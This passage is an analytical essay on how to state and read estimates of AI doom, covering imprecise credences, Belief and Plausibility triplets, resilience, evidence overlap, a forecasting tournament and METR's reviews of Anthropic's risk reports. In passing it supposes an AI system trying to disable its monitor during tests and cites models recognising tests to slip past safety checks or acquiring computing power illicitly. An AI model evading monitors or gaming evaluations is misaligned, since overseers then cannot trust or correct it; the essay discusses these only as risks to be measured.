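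Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, explains Joyce's version of imprecise credences by comparing your state of mind to a committee. Each member is a probability function, and you hold only the opinions that all the members share. If every function gives doom a probability below 50%, you think doom is less likely than not. If their probabilities range from 2% to 30%, you are neither more than 10% confident of doom, nor less than 10% confident, nor exactly 10% confident.

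An example from Elga shows the attraction of publishing a range. A stranger pulls three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste. How confident should you be that the next thing will be toothpaste? It's hard to see why 44% would be a better answer than 21% or 78%. People asked for a p(doom) may well feel they are in the same position.

Carr replies that ranges are just as hard to justify. If the evidence is too vague to justify exactly 44%, it can hardly justify 20–80% over 20–80.001%. Defenders of imprecise credences could say that several ranges are equally rational, but then several exact credences might be equally rational too, and the argument against exact credences fails. They could instead say that 0–100% is the only rational answer unless you know the objective chances. But we almost never know those, so we would have to answer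 0–100% to nearly every question.

Starting at 0–100% also makes it hard to learn. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes this objection, which Roger White and Aron Vallinder have raised. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, so you consider every opinion about it short of certainty. Some of those opinions favour tails so strongly that a hundred heads in a row would barely change them. Your range for the probability of heads would therefore still be close to 0–100%. A speaker who treats doom the same way could read every report METR publishes and end up with almost the same range.

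The remaining option is to give some functions more weight than others, so that the range fades out at the edges. Carr asks what the weights stand for, and the natural answer is that they measure how confident you are that each function is what the evidence supports. In that case you don't need an imprecise credence, because you can have an exact credence in doom and be uncertain whether it is the right one.

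Carr's view and Joyce's can lead to different decisions. One example is the safeguard that costs 27 units and is worth 100 if doom is coming. On Carr's view, people should normally act on their credence in an event, not on their credence that this credence is rational, so someone whose credence in doom is exactly 10% should refuse the safeguard, however much they doubt the 10%. For someone with an imprecise credence of 2–30%, the probabilities above 27% favor buying it and the rest favor refusing, so neither choice is required.

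Carr's description clearly fits the speaker at result 3 better. There is only one prior, the evidence has definite contents, and together they support exactly 10%, but the speaker can't tell that they do. Carr notes that even ideally rational people may not be in a position to know what their evidence is, and so may be uncertain about what it supports.

Imprecise credences look more attractive when no prior is uniquely correct, but Carr resists them here too. In Carr's example, I promise you £100 if you wear neon yellow trousers to your lecture, and you turn up in a borderline shade. It may be indeterminate whether I owe you the money, but it doesn't follow that I owe you an indeterminate payment. Similarly, if standards of reasoning don't settle whether the evidence supports 5% or 20%, you don't automatically have to be "5–20%" confident.

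This seems right, but it doesn't help a speaker choose a number. Carr acknowledges that the view can't tell you which exact credence to have, because it holds that people with unclear evidence should withhold judgement about that. The view also concerns what rationality requires, not what people's minds are like. Carr allows that real credences may be slightly blurred, as a pain might have a strength of 0.2 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. A speaker who says "9–11%" could be describing such a blur, but one who says "2–30%" is more likely to be expressing doubt about which number is right.

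### Belief and Plausibility

In May 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, published *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief that recommends asking experts for more than a probability. Lohn asks readers how likely they are to roll a star on a die if they have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank.

Imagine a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star while the other two don't. *Belief* measures the evidence for something, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. The gap between them is your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen. You might estimate the probability of a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one.

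Lohn writes this as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*], for certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. The die's triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is *C*/(*C* + *N*), so very different triplets can give the same p(doom):

| Triplet | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

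An expert with the upper triplet has all the relevant information, and three quarters of it points to safety. An expert with the lower triplet knows almost nothing. Lohn also shows that two groups of forecasters could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%, while one group puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and the other at 25%. The groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

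These examples make a good case for asking about ignorance, but the formula for the probability needs defending. It assumes that the unknown information would divide between catastrophe and safety in the same proportion as the known information. That is fairly natural for the die, where it amounts to guessing that one of the three unseen sides has a star. For the lower triplet, it means that the answer of 25% depends entirely on 0.4% of the relevant information. If we split the ignorance evenly instead, the probability is 0.001 + 0.498 = 49.9%. Choosing between 25% and 49.9% means choosing a prior, so speakers who use a triplet still need one.

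Combining experts' estimates raises similar difficulties. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% and its Plausibility is 100%. If they are instead 85% and 80% certain of safety, one standard rule discards the conflict between them and rescales what is left, which gives a Belief of 4.2%. Another rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%.

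Lohn says an important shortcoming of these methods is that they can give varied and sometimes paradoxical results, and that none of them is always the right one. Policymakers should also be as sceptical of experts' views on the strength of the evidence as they are of experts' probabilities. Belief and Plausibility may even be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have more practice with probabilities, and there will hopefully never be enough catastrophes to check. Lohn's main aim is clearer communication. The brief recommends continuing to ask experts for a probability, and also asking how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

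Pearl points out a kind of doubt that this approach misses. Suppose you toss a coin from a faulty machine that makes 49% of its coins with two heads, 49% with two tails, and the rest fair. You have a complete probabilistic model, so the Belief and the Plausibility of heads are both 50% and there is no ignorance. But you would hardly feel sure of the 50%, since a single toss will move you almost to 0 or 100%. If the coin lands heads once and tails once, it must be fair. You are then back at 50%, but new evidence is now unlikely to move you. In Carr's terms, your credence has become more *resilient*.

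The triplet measures missing evidence rather than uncertainty about what one's evidence is. When you look at Lohn's die, you know exactly which sides you have seen and are ignorant only about the others. The triplet is therefore well suited to readers of METR's redacted assessment, who know that most of the important material is missing.

Now suppose you saw one of the blank sides only briefly, and can't tell whether you know it was blank. If you do know, your triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], as before. If you don't, it is [1/6, 1/6, 4/6], which raises the Plausibility from 4/6 to 5/6 and the probability from 1/3 to 1/2. You can't report your triplet, because you can't tell which one it is.

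Lohn's method of discounting unreliable sources is reasonable when you can't tell whether your glimpse showed you the truth, but it doesn't determine what your evidence supports. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, your Belief in Mustard's guilt is 80%, and the other 20% counts as ignorance, not as evidence of innocence. Treating your glimpse as a witness in this way assumes that you know how reliable it was, and that your evidence is the same whether or not it misled you. According to E=K, someone who learned from the glimpse has more evidence than someone whom it misled.

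### Does the number depend on the framework?

A speaker could know exactly what their evidence is and still have a wide range of probabilities because they doubt their prior. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, argues that this range is very wide for AI doom and that more evidence won't necessarily narrow it. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure on the available evidence. The probability that a large asteroid will hit the Earth is canonical, even though nobody has ever seen it happen, because astronomers agree about orbits and keep collecting relevant data.

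The argument about AI uses Bayes' rule in its odds form. Let *H* be a group of theories on which doom is likely and *L* a group on which it is unlikely:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(L\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(L)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid L)}$$

If both groups predict everything observed so far equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds. Another year without a catastrophe doesn't change them either, since both groups predicted it.

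The answer then depends entirely on the prior odds, which depend on the framework. The essay compares frameworks to programming languages. A theory that takes a few lines to state in one language may take pages in another, and under a common way of setting priors, each extra bit in a theory's shortest description halves its prior probability. Suppose doom is 80% likely on the theories in *H* and 2% likely on those in *L*. In a framework where *H* is five bits simpler, the prior odds are 32 to 1 in favour of *H*, and the probability of doom is 77.6%. In one where *L* is five bits simpler, it is 4.4%.

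People with different frameworks may also draw opposite conclusions from the same news. If a new model finds a huge number of security flaws, that is a bad sign to someone who expects AI's abilities to outrun human control, but it could be good news to someone who expects society to respond to warnings, because it might frighten governments into acting. The essay argues that such disagreements can make estimates wander instead of converging.

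In the comments, a reader objected that aliens whose planet had never been hit by a meteor could still work out what would happen if they saw one the size of the Moon heading straight for them. The reader argued that strong evidence is common, and that the world already contains more than enough information about algorithms, economics and politics for an ideal reasoner to overcome any reasonable prior about AI. The essayist replied that the aliens already agree about how meteors work, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about the mechanisms. Unlimited thinking time doesn't produce evidence that favours one theory over another.

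Much depends on how close the last fraction in the equation is to 1, and it doesn't have to be very far from 1 to matter. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely on the low-risk theories, would multiply the odds in favour of those theories by 1,024. The two frameworks would then give about 4.4% and 2%, instead of 77.6% and 4.4%. It's hard to believe that theories that differ so much about AI make the same predictions about everything we can already observe, such as how often training produces deceptive models. So the reader seems right about ideal reasoners.

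The essayist may be right about everybody else. In the project that Karger described, participants with estimates of 25% and 0.1% expected the answers to the best questions they could find to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point by 2030. But the essay's remedy is for rival camps to agree in advance on events that would have to come before a catastrophe, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million worth of computing power, and on which way each event should move their estimates. This would be pointless if evidence could never distinguish between the frameworks.

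If permissivists are right, both ends of a range over priors can be correct, each for people with different standards. But when speakers have settled on a prior and give a range because they can't tell what their evidence is, only one value in the range is correct.

The two kinds of doubt also need different remedies. Suppose the speaker at result 3 is unsure whether to use the prior used so far or another that makes doom half as likely at every result. The second prior gives candidates of 1%, 5% and 15%, so the full range is 1–30%. If philosophers could show that the original prior was correct, the range would shrink only to 2–30%. If the company labeled its chart instead, the speaker would know that the result was 3, and the range would shrink to 2–4%.

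## What do readers need in order to use the report?

Someone who reads "10%" or "2–30%" may want to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, decide how much to change their mind when new evidence appears, or combine the estimate with other people's. The speaker's doubt about what their evidence is matters for only some of these uses.

### One decision

Suppose we would lose 100 units of value in doom, and a safeguard that uses 12 units would prevent the loss. A reader with credence *p* in doom should expect to gain 100*p* − 12 by adopting the safeguard, so they should adopt it if *p* is above 12%.

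Nora and Felix are both 10% confident of doom. Nora can't think of anything she might learn that would change her mind. Felix has read that a safety test came out at 2, 3 or 4, with equal probability, and he knows that these results make doom 1%, 4% and 25% likely. Nora's expected gain is 10 − 12 = −2. Felix's is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1-12)+\tfrac{1}{3}(4-12)+\tfrac{1}{3}(25-12)=-2$$

Neither should buy. Expected utility is linear in probability, so each extra percentage point adds the same amount, and the average of Felix's three gains equals the gain at his average probability. The spread therefore doesn't affect a single choice that he has to make now.

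But the speaker's uncertainty becomes irrelevant only once the credence is fixed. The speaker who glimpsed result 3 on the unlabelled chart has evidence that supports 10%, and could publish 10%, the 14% average of the candidates, or "2–30%". A reader who adopts 10% as their own credence refuses the safeguard, while one who adopts 14%, or the range's midpoint of 16%, buys it. These readers need to know which number to act on, not how unsure the speaker is.

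### Rules that penalise ambiguity

Not everyone accepts expected utility as a guide when the probabilities are unclear. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour they have to bet on. Economists have since proposed decision rules that allow for this preference, and under these rules the range does affect a single choice.

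Under the best-known rule, from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989), you judge each option by its worst expected result across all the probabilities you consider possible. With a range of 2–30%, going without the safeguard has a worst expected loss of 30 units, so the safeguard is worth up to 30 units to you. A milder rule also uses the weights. You square the expected loss under each candidate probability, average the squares, and take the square root. With equal weights on 2%, 10% and 30%, this gives √((4 + 100 + 900)/3), or about 18 units. For somebody who acts on a single credence of 10%, the safeguard is worth at most 10 units.

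The worst-case rule doesn't always favour precautions. Suppose a loss of 100 units is certain unless a rescue programme works, and the programme's chance of working is somewhere between 2% and 30%. Its worst expected benefit is 2 units, so a policymaker who follows the rule would pay no more than that for it. The same policymaker could spend heavily on insurance against a danger of unknown size and almost nothing on a promising but unproven way to reduce it.

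The rule is also very sensitive to the top of the range. If the speaker adds a candidate of 60%, however unlikely, the most that the reader should pay for the safeguard doubles from 30 to 60. Speakers mean different things by their ranges, so a reader who applies this rule to a published range could spend a lot because of a number that the speaker included out of politeness to a colleague.

### When the reader can wait

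Nora and Felix should behave differently if they can wait. Suppose the company will publish the exact test result next year, and the safeguard will still cost 12. Nora gains nothing by waiting. Felix will buy the safeguard only if the result is 4, which has a 1/3 chance and would give him an expected gain of 25 − 12 = 13 units. Waiting is therefore worth about 4.3 units to him, minus whatever he risks if doom might arrive within the year.

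To value waiting, Felix needs the spread over test results, 1–25%. If he used the candidate evidential probabilities, 2%, 10% and 30%, he would value waiting at (30 − 12)/3 = 6 units. That is too much, because he will learn how likely doom is given the published result, but he won't be in the position of someone who has glimpsed a 4.

### How far a number would move

The effect of new information is easiest to calculate for an event that can happen repeatedly. Suppose evaluators run the same test on an AI system many times, and in some runs it tries to disable its monitor. The chance of an attempt is the same in every run, but nobody knows what it is. Two evaluators each put the probability of an attempt in the next run at 10%.

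Statisticians often describe opinions about an unknown chance with a *Beta distribution*, written Beta(*a*, *b*). The probability of an attempt on the next run is then *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each run with an attempt adds 1 to *a*, and each run without one adds 1 to *b*. The first evaluator's opinion is Beta(1, 9), roughly what you might think after seeing one attempt in ten runs. The second evaluator's is Beta(10, 90), roughly what you might think after seeing ten attempts in a hundred runs.

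| What happens next | Beta(1, 9) | Beta(10, 90) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% | 10% |
| One attempt | 18.2% | 10.9% |
| One run without an attempt | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| Ten attempts in a row | 55% | 18.2% |

Ten attempts in a row change the second evaluator's estimate exactly as much as a single attempt changes the first's. A reader can't predict this if both report only "10%".

The philosopher Brian Skyrms named this property *resiliency* in 1977, and most people now call it resilience. A probability is resilient if new information would change it little. Skyrms measured this by the most the probability could change after learning any of a chosen list of propositions. If the list covers only the outcome of the next run, the largest change is 8.2 points for the first evaluator and 0.9 for the second.

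In 2020 Gregory Lewis, a doctor who writes about forecasting, proposed that people should publish an exact figure and state its resilience, rather than blur the figure to look modest. For example, you could say that a famine is 12% likely, but that you'd expect your estimate to move by 6 points after another five hours of work. Or you could say how far you expect to be from a better forecaster. Lewis argues that rounding 12% to "about 10%" discards information and puts an error of one sixth into every later calculation that uses it. He cites research in which sorting forecasts into seven broad groups made everyone's accuracy significantly worse. Rounding to the nearest 10% did no detectable harm to ordinary forecasters' accuracy, although Lewis suspects the harm was too small to detect.

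A commenter on the proposal preferred ranges, because sometimes several numbers seem equally justified, or none does. Many people feel roughly this way about doom. That is a reason to report a range as well as the resilience, since a range doesn't show how resilient an estimate is. "2–30%" could come from someone who expects to settle on a figure within a week, or from someone who has thought about AI for twenty years and never expects to settle on one.

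### Resilience without repetition

Doom can happen at most once, and nobody would survive to update on it, so a speaker can't report a p(doom) as Beta(1, 9) and invite readers to update it by counting occurrences. But the speaker can still report how resilient the probability is, because other events can also change how likely doom is.

In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and members of the public 35%. Forecasters mostly expected such events to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

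How should an event like this change a p(doom)? It would show that AI can do serious damage, but some of the Institute's forecasters expected warning events to bring in protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Suppose two speakers both think that a major accident is 25% likely by 2031, and both put doom at 10%. They could give these conditional figures:

| | Doom, if there is an accident | Doom, if there isn't | Overall |
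|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker who expects governments to fail | 16% | 8% | 10% |
| Speaker who expects governments to respond | 7% | 11% | 10% |

The same accident should make one of them more worried and the other less. If the first speaker reported only that their estimate might move by 6 points, readers would know that it isn't very resilient, but not which way it would move. With the conditional figures, readers know both, and they can check later whether the speakers changed their estimates as they said they would.

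Another advantage of conditional figures is that speakers can know them even when they can't tell what their evidence is. If the result on the unlabelled chart is 3, learning the exact result could move the speaker's 10% by as much as 15 points, to 25%. If the result is 2, their evidence supports 2%, and learning the exact result could move that by at most 2 points, to 4%. The speaker can't tell whether the result is 2 or 3, so they can't tell how resilient their number is. But they do know that doom is 25% likely if the result turns out to be 4, whatever the chart showed.

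Lewis also suggests saying how much your probability would change after more thought. This works best for doubts about logic. Amy is 50% confident that her package has arrived, but a few minutes of working it out on paper would raise that to 100%. Someone who doubts whether they know a test result could think for a month without changing their probability. So "I don't expect to change my mind if I think longer" is no evidence that a speaker has little doubt about the number.

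### Counting the same evidence twice

Readers usually see more than one p(doom). Suppose two people start at 2%, and both move to 10% after reading METR's assessment of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Each person's odds have risen from 1:49 to 1:9, a factor of about 5.4. A reader who also starts at 2% and treats the two updates as independent evidence would apply this factor twice and arrive at 38%. A third speaker who made the same update after reading the same assessment would move the reader to 77%. The right answer is 10% however many speakers there are, because they are all passing on the same evidence.

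In most cases speakers share some of their evidence and not the rest. Write *S* for the evidence that both have, and *A* and *B* for what only one of them has. If the speakers use the same prior, and *A* and *B* are independent of each other once we know *S* and whether doom is coming, then

$$\text{odds}(h\mid A,B,S)=\frac{\text{odds}(h\mid A,S)\times \text{odds}(h\mid B,S)}{\text{odds}(h\mid S)}$$

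The speakers publish the two figures on top of the fraction. Nobody publishes the figure underneath, and the answer depends heavily on it. If both speakers say 10%, the results are:

| Doom, on the shared evidence alone | Doom, on all the evidence |
|---|---|
| 2% | 37.7% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 2.8% |

In the bottom row, the shared evidence is alarming, and each speaker has separate grounds for thinking things are better than they look. A reader who knew this should be less worried than either speaker. In the top row, the reader should be far more worried, even though the published numbers are the same in every row.

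So speakers who want others to combine their numbers should say what the numbers are based on. They can do this even when they are unsure what their evidence is. A speaker who can't tell whether they *know* that progress at Anthropic has sped up can still say that they read METR's assessment. A list of what each speaker has read is enough to reveal most of the overlap in their evidence.

Readers learn less from a published probability when the evidence behind it is confidential. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) warns that nobody can develop safety standards while they have to rely on opaque judgement. She notes that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. If three employees of one company say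 10% and their evidence is confidential, a reader can't tell whether they have separate reasons or are all relying on the same internal memo.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment that comes close to testing whether full disclosure of reasons would make the probabilities converge. This was the project with 22 participants that Karger described. It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. For eight weeks they read background material, wrote out their reasons and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31.

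The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the other group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants didn't attribute their changes of mind to the arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said one reason was that policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

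Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations about the next few years explain little of it, since the participants expected that answering even the best questions they found would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. One of these questions was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would conclude before 2030 that AI systems had dangerous abilities to act on their own.

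A question can change both sides' forecasts a lot without bringing them to agreement. For at least half the people in each group, the Institute found a question that was at least 5–10% as informative as learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe. It illustrates this with a worried participant who starts at 25% and would move to 6.2% or 29.7% depending on the answer, and a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to 3.37% or 0.41%. The worried participant's probability remains above the sceptic's after every answer.

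The project did show where the two groups disagree. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor guide to the future. These look like differences in priors, so exchanging evidence is unlikely to remove them quickly.

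Much of the remaining disagreement was about timing and which outcomes count. When asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms, including very low human wellbeing and large falls in population, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the worried group gave 40%. A reader who saw only 0.12% and 20% would not know that the groups were so close on this question. The gap may also not matter for some decisions. One participant thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policies, since both are much too high.

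Eight weeks may have been too short, or people who volunteer to represent a side may be unusually hard to persuade. The participants thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would be among the most informative evidence they could get. That would make sense if peers change their minds for good reasons, but it also means that future agreement between them might provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

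### Reporting likelihood and confidence separately

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts have had to publish uncertain judgements for decades, and both have adopted rules that separate how likely something is from how good the basis for that judgement is.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its authors rate their confidence from very low to very high, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. It has a separate scale for likelihood, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. Readers don't absorb these definitions well and tend to take "very likely" to mean about 65–75%.

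US intelligence agencies use a similar scale, set out in a 2015 directive, but with different boundaries, such as 5–20% for "very unlikely". The directive also tells analysts not to state a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers easily confuse the two in a sentence like "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely".

Neither scale would suit p(doom) without changes. On the IPCC's scale, speakers who put doom at 2% and at 9% could both correctly call it "very unlikely", which hides a difference that matters a great deal when the outcome is extinction. Separating probability from confidence is more useful than the verbal labels. Hinton, for instance, could give 10–20% and add that he has very low confidence in this figure, so readers wouldn't have to learn from a different interview that he thinks nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

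"Very low confidence" is ambiguous. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2018 that the intelligence agencies' notion of confidence combines three things: how reliable the available evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much the judgement would change in response to new information. A judgement can do well on one of these and badly on another. METR's staff had reliable evidence from inside Anthropic but thought it open to several interpretations. The participants in the eight-week argument disagreed enormously, yet expected the next few years to change little. Only the third helps a reader decide whether to wait before acting, so a decision-maker who hears "low confidence" can't tell whether waiting would help. Friedman and Zeckhauser recommend reporting the three separately, and in their experiments national security professionals responded differently to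 each.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

AI companies already publish graded judgements about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses words to rate the risk of catastrophe from several kinds of misalignment, meaning AI systems with aims that their developers didn't intend. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) explains that the company raised its rating of such a risk from "very low" in February to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Readers can tell from the labels that the estimate rose, but not whether it rose by half or by a factor of ten.

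Part of the report also raises the problem of shared evidence. Anthropic claims that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It supports this with four narrower claims, two using the word "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models and with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, how the company trained the current models, and tests of the finished models. Four moderately strong reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent, but they add up to much less if a model could have slipped past all four for the same reason, such as recognising when it is being tested. Anthropic mentions in a separate list of limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

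In October METR published an outside opinion by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its July models low. Separately, they said that the report was "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and that they weren't confident Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

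A single number would not have conveyed both that the risk is low and that the evidence can't rule out a high risk. These claims are compatible, and a reader who heard only one of them would be either too relaxed or too alarmed. Jurkovic and colleagues also explained that their best guess was low mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. Readers can therefore see that the release of a much more capable model should weaken the judgement more than the discovery of a flaw in the safeguards would.

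The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions. METR's heavily redacted November assessment included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can at least see what kinds of material are missing.

An earlier review shows more clearly why readers need to know which evidence a judgement uses. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because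 of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field.

METR therefore gave two judgements, one on the report's evidence and one on all the evidence. They differ in the same way as Hinton's two figures, but METR explained the difference. Readers need the judgement on all the evidence to decide whether the model is dangerous, and the judgement on the report's evidence to decide whether to trust the company's next report.

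### What audiences do with a range

Speakers often give a bare number because they fear they will lose the audience's trust if they admit doubt. In five experiments with 5,780 participants, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether admitting doubt reduces trust (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020).

In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in the UK, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 for the bare estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the verbal warning. The drop for the range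 was not statistically significant.

Across the four online experiments, adding a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed trust in the people who produced it (0.03). A verbal warning lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. The pattern was similar for migration, which divides British opinion far more than unemployment does. People's views on immigration didn't affect how they reacted to the uncertainty.

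In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of a real article on the BBC News website each saw one of three versions of the unemployment rate. Those who saw an estimated 3.9% with a range, "between 3.7% and 4.1%", thought the figure slightly less certain than those who saw only 3.9%, but trusted it and the statisticians just as much.

All these numbers describe the present or the past, and official statisticians have more authority than most people who state a p(doom). Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) studied forecasts. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants in total, people received advice about an uncertain event, such as the result of a sports game, then rated the advice or chose between advisers. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a range or a probability. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick an adviser who gave uncertain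 advice than one who claimed certainty. If the same is true of AI risk, a speaker loses little credibility by saying "10%, and the evidence might support anything from 2% to 30%", but more by saying that nobody really knows.

A range can keep the audience's trust without being understood. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues gave some people a range half as wide as the original and others one twice as wide. The width didn't significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. They noticed the range, but without context they apparently couldn't tell whether it was wide. Readers might therefore react to "2–30%" much as they would to "9–11%".

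Readers may also treat the values in a range that fit their existing beliefs as the most likely. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which Americans' beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced which values within a range they thought most likely. A worried reader of "2–30%" could conclude that the probability is about 30%, and a sceptic that it is about 2%. A speaker can make this harder by giving a central figure with the range, as in the BBC article.
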